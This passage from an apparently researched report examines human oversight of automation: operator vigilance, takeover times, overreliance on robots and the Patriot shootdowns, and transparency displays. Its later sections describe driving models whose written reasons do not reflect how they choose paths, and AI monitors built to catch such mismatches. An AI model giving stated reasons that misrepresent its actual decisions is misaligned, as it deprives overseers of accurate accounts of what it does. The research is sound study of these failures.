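Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has no time for this.

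Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why she wants automatic systems to fail obviously.

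Her remedies are to let operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or to train them on simulators. She adds that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Waymo's staff, for example, had moved stopped cars onto the shoulder only in training.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where very little happens. The figure comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem after radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they were on watch. In his two-hour task, the decline was most marked after 30 minutes, but *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites later work that found a decline within five minutes.

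*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews explanations for why observers miss more targets the longer they watch. Observers may become worse at telling targets from harmless events, or they may demand stronger evidence before reacting. Suppose an operator's impression of danger averages 0 for harmless scenes and 2 for hazards, with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator reacts to anything above 1. The operator catches 84 per cent of hazards and reacts needlessly to 16 per cent of harmless scenes. An hour later, the operator catches only 69 per cent of hazards. If this is because hazards now make a weaker impression, averaging 1.5, the operator still reacts to 16 per cent of harmless scenes. If it is because the operator now reacts only to impressions above 1.5, needless reactions fall to 7 per cent of harmless scenes.

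People watching for hazards may catch fewer over time because they become more cautious about reacting, or because they become less able to tell hazards from harmless events. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by counting only the hazards people catch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses an argument that greater caution causes much of the measured decline. If so, it might help to tell operators that a needless reaction is better than a missed hazard. More rest would be the natural remedy for operators who have become less able to recognize hazards.

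Drivers of automated cars face the same kind of task, as the safety operator in Tempe did. Rice University (2019) describes a simulator experiment in which 60 licensed drivers only had to watch the road for hazards. They often failed to spot hazards that the automation had missed, and got worse the longer they rode. Even in the first ten minutes they detected at best about 88 per cent, according to Rice Magazine. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports a decline of up to 21 per cent after 40 minutes. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) reports a steeper decline when the car drove itself, so the monotony of the road cannot be the whole explanation.

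Robotaxi companies avoid much of this problem because their agents answer specific requests instead of watching an uneventful road. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for the same reason, but also asked who would notice if the alarm system failed. Robotaxi requests have a similar weakness, because a car does not send one when it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

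Takeover time is how long a driver takes to resume control after a request or a critical event. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

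Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver does a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Driver has more time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Car requests a takeover, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
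| Request uses sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. The effect of having more time suggests that takeover time partly measures how much drivers hurry, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner. The large effect of a single earlier takeover supports Bainbridge's case for practice.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than simulator participants who were given another task.

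Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 more than 9.6. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

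A fast takeover does not mean that the driver understands the situation. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, instead tested what people knew about the traffic. They showed 34 participants animated scenes of a three-lane road for between 1 and 20 seconds. Participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may therefore know that there is a car in the next lane, but not how quickly it is catching up.

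Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

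In cases with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the driver took over, so a car's safety systems should stay active for a few seconds after a takeover. This does not show that the takeovers caused the danger, because a closing gap keeps closing until the car slows down. For example, a 30-metre gap that closes at 5 metres per second leaves 6 seconds before a collision. If nobody brakes for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and the time to 4.8 seconds.

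The drivers seem to have had reasons for taking over. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then applied it to the automated driving before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted.

### Following a robot that has just failed

An operator can err by following a machine's judgment when they could have known it was wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting a judgment that was right (underreliance). *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overreliance on robots. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it took a roundabout route that included a wrong room.

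While the participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Outside the door, participants found the same robot pointing towards an exit they had not used before, though they could also have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

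The main result is hard to interpret. The robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was not obviously a mistake. Participants knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that the researchers would not send them into danger. They may also have thought that a robot that navigated poorly could still identify the emergency exits. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, people became less willing to follow a robot after it failed, so the result may depend on the setting.

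The sample was also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just performed badly, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all 13 people in that group followed it. The participants were users rather than operators, and an operator who knew why the robot had taken the wrong route might have judged it differently.

### Imperfect advice and unreliable help

Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, in *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, tested how people use advice that is sometimes wrong. They asked 200 people online to help a robot that had failed to fetch a cup, for instance because a jug was hiding it. Participants chose from 17 actions and saw a recorded video of each result. Some received suggested actions, some suggested diagnoses, some both and some neither. The suggestions were right 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time.

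Suggested actions helped people solve the problem more than diagnoses did. All 20 participants who received actions that were always right succeeded within the limit of 20 steps. The lowest success rate was 60 per cent, in the group that received only diagnoses, which were right 90 per cent of the time. Across all groups, success was lowest when the advice was 90 per cent accurate, lower even than at 80 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues think people trusted the 90 per cent advice too much.

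The timing of the errors may explain this. Both groups received wrong suggestions at the second step, but the 80 per cent group received more at the fifth, which may have made them more cautious. But each group had only 20 people, so the dip could be partly due to chance. When 12 out of 20 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent. Participants rated the interface as equally usable whatever its accuracy, so designers can't count on users to complain about bad advice.

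People sometimes have good reasons to keep using an unreliable robot. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people sort objects with a remote robot arm. When the robot made no errors, participants took 44 seconds if it did everything under their supervision, 83 seconds if they moved the arm and it did the grasping and placing, and 116 seconds if they controlled the arm manually throughout. But they looked at the relevant parts of the screen only 48 per cent of the time while supervising, against 71 per cent under manual control.

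The researchers then made the robot fail in one to three of its six actions. When errors were occasional, 12 of the 13 participants still preferred to supervise the robot. When errors were frequent, five preferred to supervise it and five preferred to control it manually. Participants were more willing to keep using the robot if its errors were easy to correct, such as a slightly misplaced object.

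Suppose a correct action by the robot saves 10 seconds and a wrong one takes 15 seconds to correct. The robot then saves time overall if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If a correction takes only 2 seconds, being right 17 per cent of the time is enough. When corrections are this quick, using a robot that often fails is not overreliance, provided the operator catches the errors. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment mostly did, and only 7 of 78 supervised trials with an unreliable robot were unsuccessful. But some participants gave up on the robot and did most of the task by hand, which may have been underreliance.

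### The Patriot shootdowns

Military crews have also deferred to a machine, with fatal results. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them automatically or on its crew's command.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's. The aircraft's descent matched the software's criteria for such missiles, and it did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from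 all over the world. The board thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target. They had little independent evidence to check the classification against. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their view of other traffic in the area. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The board found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited.

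On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters had ordered the battery to ready its launchers. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it then fired without a separate human decision.

In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine and mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false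 alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. Crews who knew only that the software was right about aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time would greatly underestimate how often its missile warnings were wrong.

The board recommended involving operators more, but a Patriot crew that sees only the software's classification can do little more than repeat it. To catch the software's errors, operators need time and a separate source of evidence, such as the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

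### When two judges beat one

Suppose a robot is right in 85 per cent of cases and its operator in 80 per cent, each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 29 per cent of cases, made up of 17 per cent where the robot is right and 12 per cent where the operator is. To do better than the robot alone, the pair has to settle more than about 59 per cent (17/29) of its disagreements correctly. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, they will be right in 82.5 per cent of all cases, which is worse than the robot alone.

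In practice, the robot's and the operator's errors are often not independent. Smoke can hide a survivor from both the software and the operator, especially if the operator sees only the robot's camera picture. The table shows what happens if the robot and the operator are each as accurate as before but are both wrong in 10 per cent of cases instead of 3.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
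| Both right | 68% | 75% |
| Only the robot right | 17% | 10% |
| Only the operator right | 12% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Disagreements they must settle correctly to beat the robot | 59% | 67% |
| Accuracy if they settle every disagreement correctly | 97% | 90% |

When the operator and the robot tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, but the answers they agree on are right only 88 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when their errors are independent. In the extreme case, where the operator is wrong whenever the robot is, even settling every disagreement correctly cannot raise accuracy above the robot's 85 per cent.

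A second judge helps most when they have different information from the first, and when there is a way to tell which of the two is right in a particular case. A rule based only on average accuracy would always favour the robot, so the operator's answer would never affect the decision.

### Following the more confident judge

When two operators disagree, their confidence might show whom to follow. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, tested this with people who drove two simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each. The participants then judged which robot had responded with less delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the answers of 80 people into 3,160 imaginary pairs and looked at the trials on which the two members disagreed.

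Overall, following the more confident person in a pair was more accurate than following the better performer. This rule worked best when the two were similarly skilled. When their success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points, always following the better performer was more accurate. The rule also failed when neither person's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, but it worked when only one person's did. For pairs in which both people's confidence did, the paper reports a significant gain, but the test statistic it gives is too small to support that.

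The participants never met, so the study did not cover pairs in which one person persuades or outranks the other. It also used each person's answers in up to 79 pairs, which makes the statistical results look more certain than they are.

In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) paired people with a computer adviser on a similar task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. The adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. One version's confidence ratings were based on data from earlier participants whose confidence was a good guide to whether they were right, and the other's on data from participants whose confidence was a poor guide.

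Participants who changed their answers corrected a mistake about four times as often as they introduced one with the first version, but only slightly more often with the second. Following the more confident party was again more accurate than letting the person decide. With the informative adviser, this rule was right 64.3 per cent of the time and the person 60.2 per cent.

The paper also gives a figure of 75 per cent for the same rule and adviser without explaining the difference. The lower figure, 64.3 per cent, probably covers only disagreements. Two independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time are both right in 49 per cent of cases and disagree in 42 per cent. If they settle 64.3 per cent of their disagreements correctly, their joint decisions are right in 76 per cent of all cases, close to the higher figure. With the uninformative adviser, the rule reached 70.5 per cent,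 hardly better than one judge alone.

This adviser did not observe the robots, so nothing about a particular drive could mislead both it and the person it advised. A real robot and its operator often look at the same picture, which could mislead them both. The robot's confidence may also be as unreliable as OpenVLA's was on its longer tasks.

If a rescue robot is always 99 per cent confident, a rule that follows the more confident party will almost always choose the robot's answer, even if smoke reduces its accuracy to 60 per cent while its operator, who has a separate thermal camera, is still right 80 per cent of the time. Before adopting such a rule, engineers should check how often the more confident party was right in past disagreements, both in clear air and in smoke. They should also record the operator's answer before showing the robot's, because seeing the robot's answer first may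 influence the operator's.

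## Making a robot's decisions understandable to its operator

An operator who knows how confident a robot is may still not know what it is doing. When the rescue robot turns round in the corridor, the operator needs to know what state the robot is in, what it will do next and why. A screen that shows "returning to base" gives the robot's state and its next movement. But the operator can't judge whether to let it return without knowing whether its battery is low or it has lost its map. In the ISAE experiment, two participants saw that the robot was returning to base but missed the battery warning that explained why.

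### Where opacity comes from

Some robots are opaque because the operator cannot see which mode they are in. The same push on a joystick may steer the robot in one mode and do nothing in another, which is a common source of automation surprise. This is the easiest kind of opacity to remove, because the software already stores the current mode and only has to display it.

Plans that a computer finds by optimisation are harder to explain. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, studied a robot that plans with a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP). The robot keeps a probability for each fact it cannot observe directly, such as whether gunmen are inside a building, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

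Suppose such a robot scouts buildings for a soldier, whose protective gear prevents any injury but takes 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. If the designers treat an injury as equal to 500 lost seconds, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, satisfies p × 500 > 60, or p > 0.12. The robot will declare a building safe at 11 per cent and dangerous at 13 per cent. The soldier is unlikely to guess that "safe" means only that the danger doesn't justify a minute's delay.

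A learned network may contain no figure for injuries to look up. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model from NVIDIA. They point out that the internal workings of such models are not expressed in terms of vehicles, lanes or right of way, so reading the parameters does not explain why the model chose a turn.

Trade secrecy adds to the problem, because no display can make up for information that a company withholds. Anyone can download Alpamayo, but NVIDIA trained it on proprietary data. In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber AV Labs, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore had to test it in a simulator that looked unlike its training data. They add that Alpamayo's developers report how well its stated reasons agree with its actions but have not published their method.

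### Displays of state, plans and uncertainty

Designers can organise a display using the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model applies Endsley's three stages to the robot, so the display shows the robot's current state and goal, the reasoning behind its plan, and the outcome it expects, including how uncertain that outcome is. For the rescue robot, the three lines might be "returning to base, battery at 18 per cent", "the way back uses 12 per cent" and "arrival in six minutes, 95 per cent likely".

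*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned design that uses this model for a firefighting robot, but reports no tests of the display. The researchers had already developed software that identifies which constraint made a motion plan fail, such as an obstacle or the reach of the arm. When the robot explained its errors in this way, people trusted it more and did the task better.

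Standards and research papers contain many requirements for such displays. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into 21 categories. They include showing the status of the automation, announcing mode changes and warning people when the robot lacks the data to give advice. The categories also fitted 412 of 448 requirements from other sources. The taxonomy is a good checklist for engineers, but it is not evidence that operators understand a robot that meets the requirements.

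*Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes) describes a test of how to display uncertainty. Participants wore a headset and searched a grid of boxes for hidden mines with the help of a simulated drone. The headset showed arrows to the next recommended box, a heatmap of where the mines probably were, or both.

The drone's sensor gave a false alarm for 10 per cent of empty boxes and missed 1 per cent of mines. If one box in ten hides a mine, the probability that a single alarm indicates a mine is only 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.09), or 52 per cent. An arrow suggesting a route does not show this uncertainty. With arrows alone, some participants treated every suggestion as correct, while others often ignored the suggestions. Participants found the combined display of arrows and heatmap more trustworthy and easier to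 interpret than either part alone, and they departed from the suggested route more often than with arrows alone. Arrows, with or without the heatmap, made participants faster than the heatmap alone. The combination did not significantly reduce stress.

Participants were confused when the arrows suddenly changed direction because the drone had found a better route. Luebbers and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty for changing the route, so that the software changes it only when the gain is worthwhile, and explaining the change when it happens. They advise against explaining everything, because people stop responding to explanations they see all the time.

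### Explanations generated from the robot's plan

Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote sentence templates that a robot fills in from its POMDP. One template gives the robot's confidence in its decision, and another lists what its sensors detected. Others give the probability of an injury, the error rate of a sensor or the expected effects of an action on safety and time.

They tested some of these in an online game. In each of three missions, participants searched eight buildings after a simulated robot had declared each one safe or dangerous. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died and had to start again. For some participants the robot was always right, while for others its camera sometimes missed gunmen. Wang, Pynadath and Hill describe the same experiment in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, but without the two-sensor explanation. The table shows the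 results for the robot with the faulty camera.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by participants | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |

The two-sensor explanation reported readings from the chemical detector and the camera. Even if people realised the camera was faulty, they couldn't tell whether a building it showed as empty contained gunmen. The three-sensor version added a microphone that could pick up suspicious conversations, which gave people separate evidence about the same danger.

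Trust rose by almost two points although the robot made just as many mistakes. This looks like overreliance, but the decisions suggest otherwise. The robot was wrong in 16.7 per cent of cases, or one in six. If participants followed a share a of its right recommendations and a share b of its wrong ones, then

decisions that followed the robot = (5/6)a + (1/6)b

correct decisions = (5/6)a + (1/6)(1 − b)

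From these equations, participants who had no explanation followed the robot an estimated 78 per cent of the time when it was right (a) and 57 per cent of the time when it was wrong (b). For those who saw the robot's confidence, the estimates are 96 and 28 per cent. If the robot's error rate was the same in both groups, this suggests that the explanation made people follow the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Someone who always followed the robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time, which is more often than participants without an explanation but less often than those who saw its confidence.

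*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations* contrasts this with earlier studies in which people received an explanation before they started working with the machine. That explanation served more as an excuse, and could make people trust an unreliable system more without helping them recognise its errors. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring what people do as well as the trust they report in the robot, and the faulty-camera results support this recommendation.

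Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. The researchers excluded 18 of 220 participants because of incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, so the people left in those groups may have been more patient than average. The confidence figure was unusually informative because readings from the working sensors conflicted with the faulty camera's, which lowered the figure when the robot was wrong. If the robot had only a camera, the figure might have stayed high even when the robot was wrong.

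### Motion that shows what the robot has inferred

A robot arm that helps a person reach for something can show which object it thinks they want by the way it moves. The most efficient path often doesn't reveal this. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, an arm that heads straight for the tissue could equally be heading for the cup. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm choose a movement m that also distinguishes between the objects. It maximises

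w × L(m) − d(m)

where d(m) is the remaining distance to the inferred goal and w is the importance of being clear. L(m) measures how clearly the movement points to that goal:

L(m) = ln p(m | inferred goal) − ln p(m | most similar other goal)

Here p(m | goal) is the probability that a person who wanted that goal would make the same movement. Suppose moving straight ahead leaves 20 centimetres to go and has a probability of 0.30 for the tissue and 0.27 for the cup, so L is 0.11. Moving slightly to the left leaves 20.5 centimetres and has probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06, so L is 1.39. With w = 0 the arm goes straight ahead. With w = 1 the scores are −19.9 and −19.1, so the arm moves to the left, which leaves it half a centimetre further to go but makes its guess clear.

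In a simulation with 20 participants, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the system had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing between two goals. With clearer motion they were right in 96 to 99 per cent. Some participants found the clearest setting too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Clearer motion reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent, probably because they could let go of the joystick once they saw that the arm had identified their target. The average time rose by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

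Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Clearer motion should expose the mistake sooner. But the system also takes more control as its confidence rises and the goal gets closer, and can leave the person with as little as 20 per cent of the control, so the person might see the mistake early and still struggle to correct it. They acknowledge that assertive help could make a wrong guess harder to ignore. The results also come from scenes with only two goals, and a movement that distinguishes the tissue from the cup may not distinguish it from a third object.

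### Reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models write a reason before the robot moves, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". This appeals to designers because an operator can read the reason without training. But a model could write a convincing reason even when something else caused the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that a planned path does not show that the written reasoning produced it.

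Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The training often improved the planned paths even when the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

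Training a model to drive may also weaken its understanding of causes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes than general models with the same underlying network.

### Checking a reason against the scene and the path

Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons by hand. They judged 50 to be unreliable, and 43 of these contained claims the scene did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. An operator would have received a reliable reason with a matching path in 74 of the 150 cases. The researchers chose varied scenes, so this figure does not describe ordinary driving. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40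 of 52 cases, and reasons for changing lanes in 16 of 42.

A mismatch between a robot's stated reason and its path can warn that the path is unsafe. Among paths with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built monitors that use another AI model to check for mismatches. The best monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. It was less precise at detecting unsafe paths, catching 7 of the 9 but also flagging 18 safe ones.

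The monitor needed a map of the lanes. In one scene, the model's stated reason was to nudge left round a trash bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved left as stated. Without the map, the same AI model found 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model whose reason mentioned going left or right produced a path that ended on that side. AutoVLA, a research model, did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. Some of Alpamayo's apparent mismatches may be small nudges on curved roads, because the comparison did not take lanes into account.

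### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

A stated reason can match the path without having caused it. To test this, researchers change the text but keep the camera images the same. Manalu and colleagues reversed the stated decision, replaced it with one from another scene, deleted the text or substituted meaningless filler. For each scene, they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, because any change of words can slightly alter the path. They expressed the results as a percentage of the change in path caused by blanking the cameras.

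For AutoVLA and another research model, ORION, deleting the text or inserting filler moved the path by 15.7 per cent of that amount on average, while changing the text's meaning moved it by only 3.3 per cent. The paths these models choose seem to depend on some text being present, but only slightly on its meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path by 14 to 19 per cent, so its reasons influence its driving, though much less than the images do.

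Nguyen and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different method. ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene, but an experiment showed that the text did not affect the car through its meaning. The researchers took a text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout another drive, which reduced the distance ORION planned to travel by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, reduced it by 0.846 metres.

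Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed with its actions less often but clearly influenced them. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead although the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the text. They caution that this effect is probably an upper limit, because the unfamiliar simulator may have weakened the influence of the images.

A robot arm's stated reasoning can also affect its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave an arm a corrupted instruction, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. An operator could therefore correct some robots by editing their reasoning, but a wrong edit could make a working robot fail.

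In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, so they did depend on what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but planned almost the same path.

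Foutter and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness through training. They divided a decision into what the cameras show, a description, a justification, a manoeuvre and a path, and trained a second model to check whether these fit together. A driving model rewarded for consistency scored 4 per cent higher on faithfulness than one trained with an existing alignment method, and 18 per cent higher than one trained only to reduce errors in its path. It also responded 1.6 times as well as an existing model when the researchers altered scenes in unusual ways. They note that a faithful model must pass such checks, but that a model can pass them and still choose its path in some other way.

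### Prediction may matter more than causes

An operator with a few seconds to act may not need to know what caused a robot's movement. If the robot's stated manoeuvre always matched its next movement, the statement would be a useful forecast even if it had not caused the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) presents a method meant to enforce this match. The robot generates several sequences of movements and simulates their results, and another model picks the sequence that best fits the written plan. The plan then helps determine the action, which gives the operator better reason to expect the robot to follow it.

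The match between a robot's text and its actions is less dependable when the software does not enforce it. ORION's text usually agreed with its speed, but the meaning of the text had little influence on the path. The agreement could therefore fail in an unfamiliar scene, where an operator most needs to predict what the robot will do. The operator would also need to know when not to rely on the text, so a warning that smoke is blocking the camera may be more useful than a fluent explanation of the next turn.

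The faulty-camera experiment supports this view. The confidence figure did not show a cause, yet it helped people decide at least as well as the sensor readings did. It also made them feel that they understood how the robot decided, with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 without an explanation, although a percentage does not explain how the robot works. To test whether operators actually understand the robot, designers should pause it and ask them what it will do next, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulation.

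The explanation also has to arrive in time. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) mentions a study in which people understood a robot better when explanations came earlier. But Alpamayo 1.5 can produce a new reason and path ten times a second, faster than anyone can read. A display could show the current manoeuvre continuously and add a reason only when the plan changes or a monitor finds a mismatch.

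### What a decision log must contain

An investigator has more time than an operator and does need causes. In the faulty-camera experiment, "78 per cent confident" could help a soldier decide whether to put on protective gear, but it would not help a technician find the broken camera. The separate sensor readings would. A log that answers such questions needs to cover the robot, the operator and the scene, all with synchronised times:

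| What to record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before and during the decision | Whether the robot could have detected the danger |
| Labels, tracks and confidence scores, if the robot produces them | Where a perception error began |
| The current mode and who had authority over each function | Who could have acted |
| The options the planner compared, with their scores | Why it preferred one of them |
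| The stated reason, the planned path and the lane map | Whether the path matched the reason |
| Motor commands and the actual movement | Whether the robot carried out its plan |
| What the operator's screen showed, and the operator's inputs | What the operator could have known and did |
| Software version, settings and random seed | Whether engineers can repeat the decision |

The random seed is the starting number for any random choices the software makes. With the same seed and inputs, engineers can replay a decision, then remove one object or change one sentence and see whether the robot still acts the same way. Nguyen and colleagues first checked their method by replacing each model's text with an exact copy. The planned path did not change in any of 24 experiments, so they could attribute later differences to the new text. Without such a replay, engineers can't tell whether a reason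 the model wrote in a log affected the robot's decision.

Paths and text take up little storage. If a plan has 64 points, each with two coordinates and a heading, and each value takes 4 bytes, ten plans a second add up to about 28 megabytes an hour. Camera images take up far more, so a designer may want to save them only when something goes wrong. If the robot's own alarm is the only trigger, the images of its most confident mistakes will be lost. The robot could instead hold the last few minutes of images at all times, and save them permanently whenever an operator intervenes, the robot brakes hard or someone reports a problem.

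The operator's side of the log is just as important. To explain the agent's mistake in the Austin school bus case, an investigator would need the prompt, the answer, the pictures as they appeared on the agent's screen, including any delay or loss of quality, and a record of how long the agent looked at them before answering.

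## Who is responsible for a shared decision

A log can show that a remote agent gave a wrong answer and that the car acted on it. Even when philosophers accept the same facts, they disagree about who is responsible for the harm. Most of them start from two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge.

### Control and knowledge

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Coercion and blameless ignorance count as excuses because one of these conditions was not properly met. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Few philosophers think that today's robots meet this condition, so the blame falls on people or on nobody.

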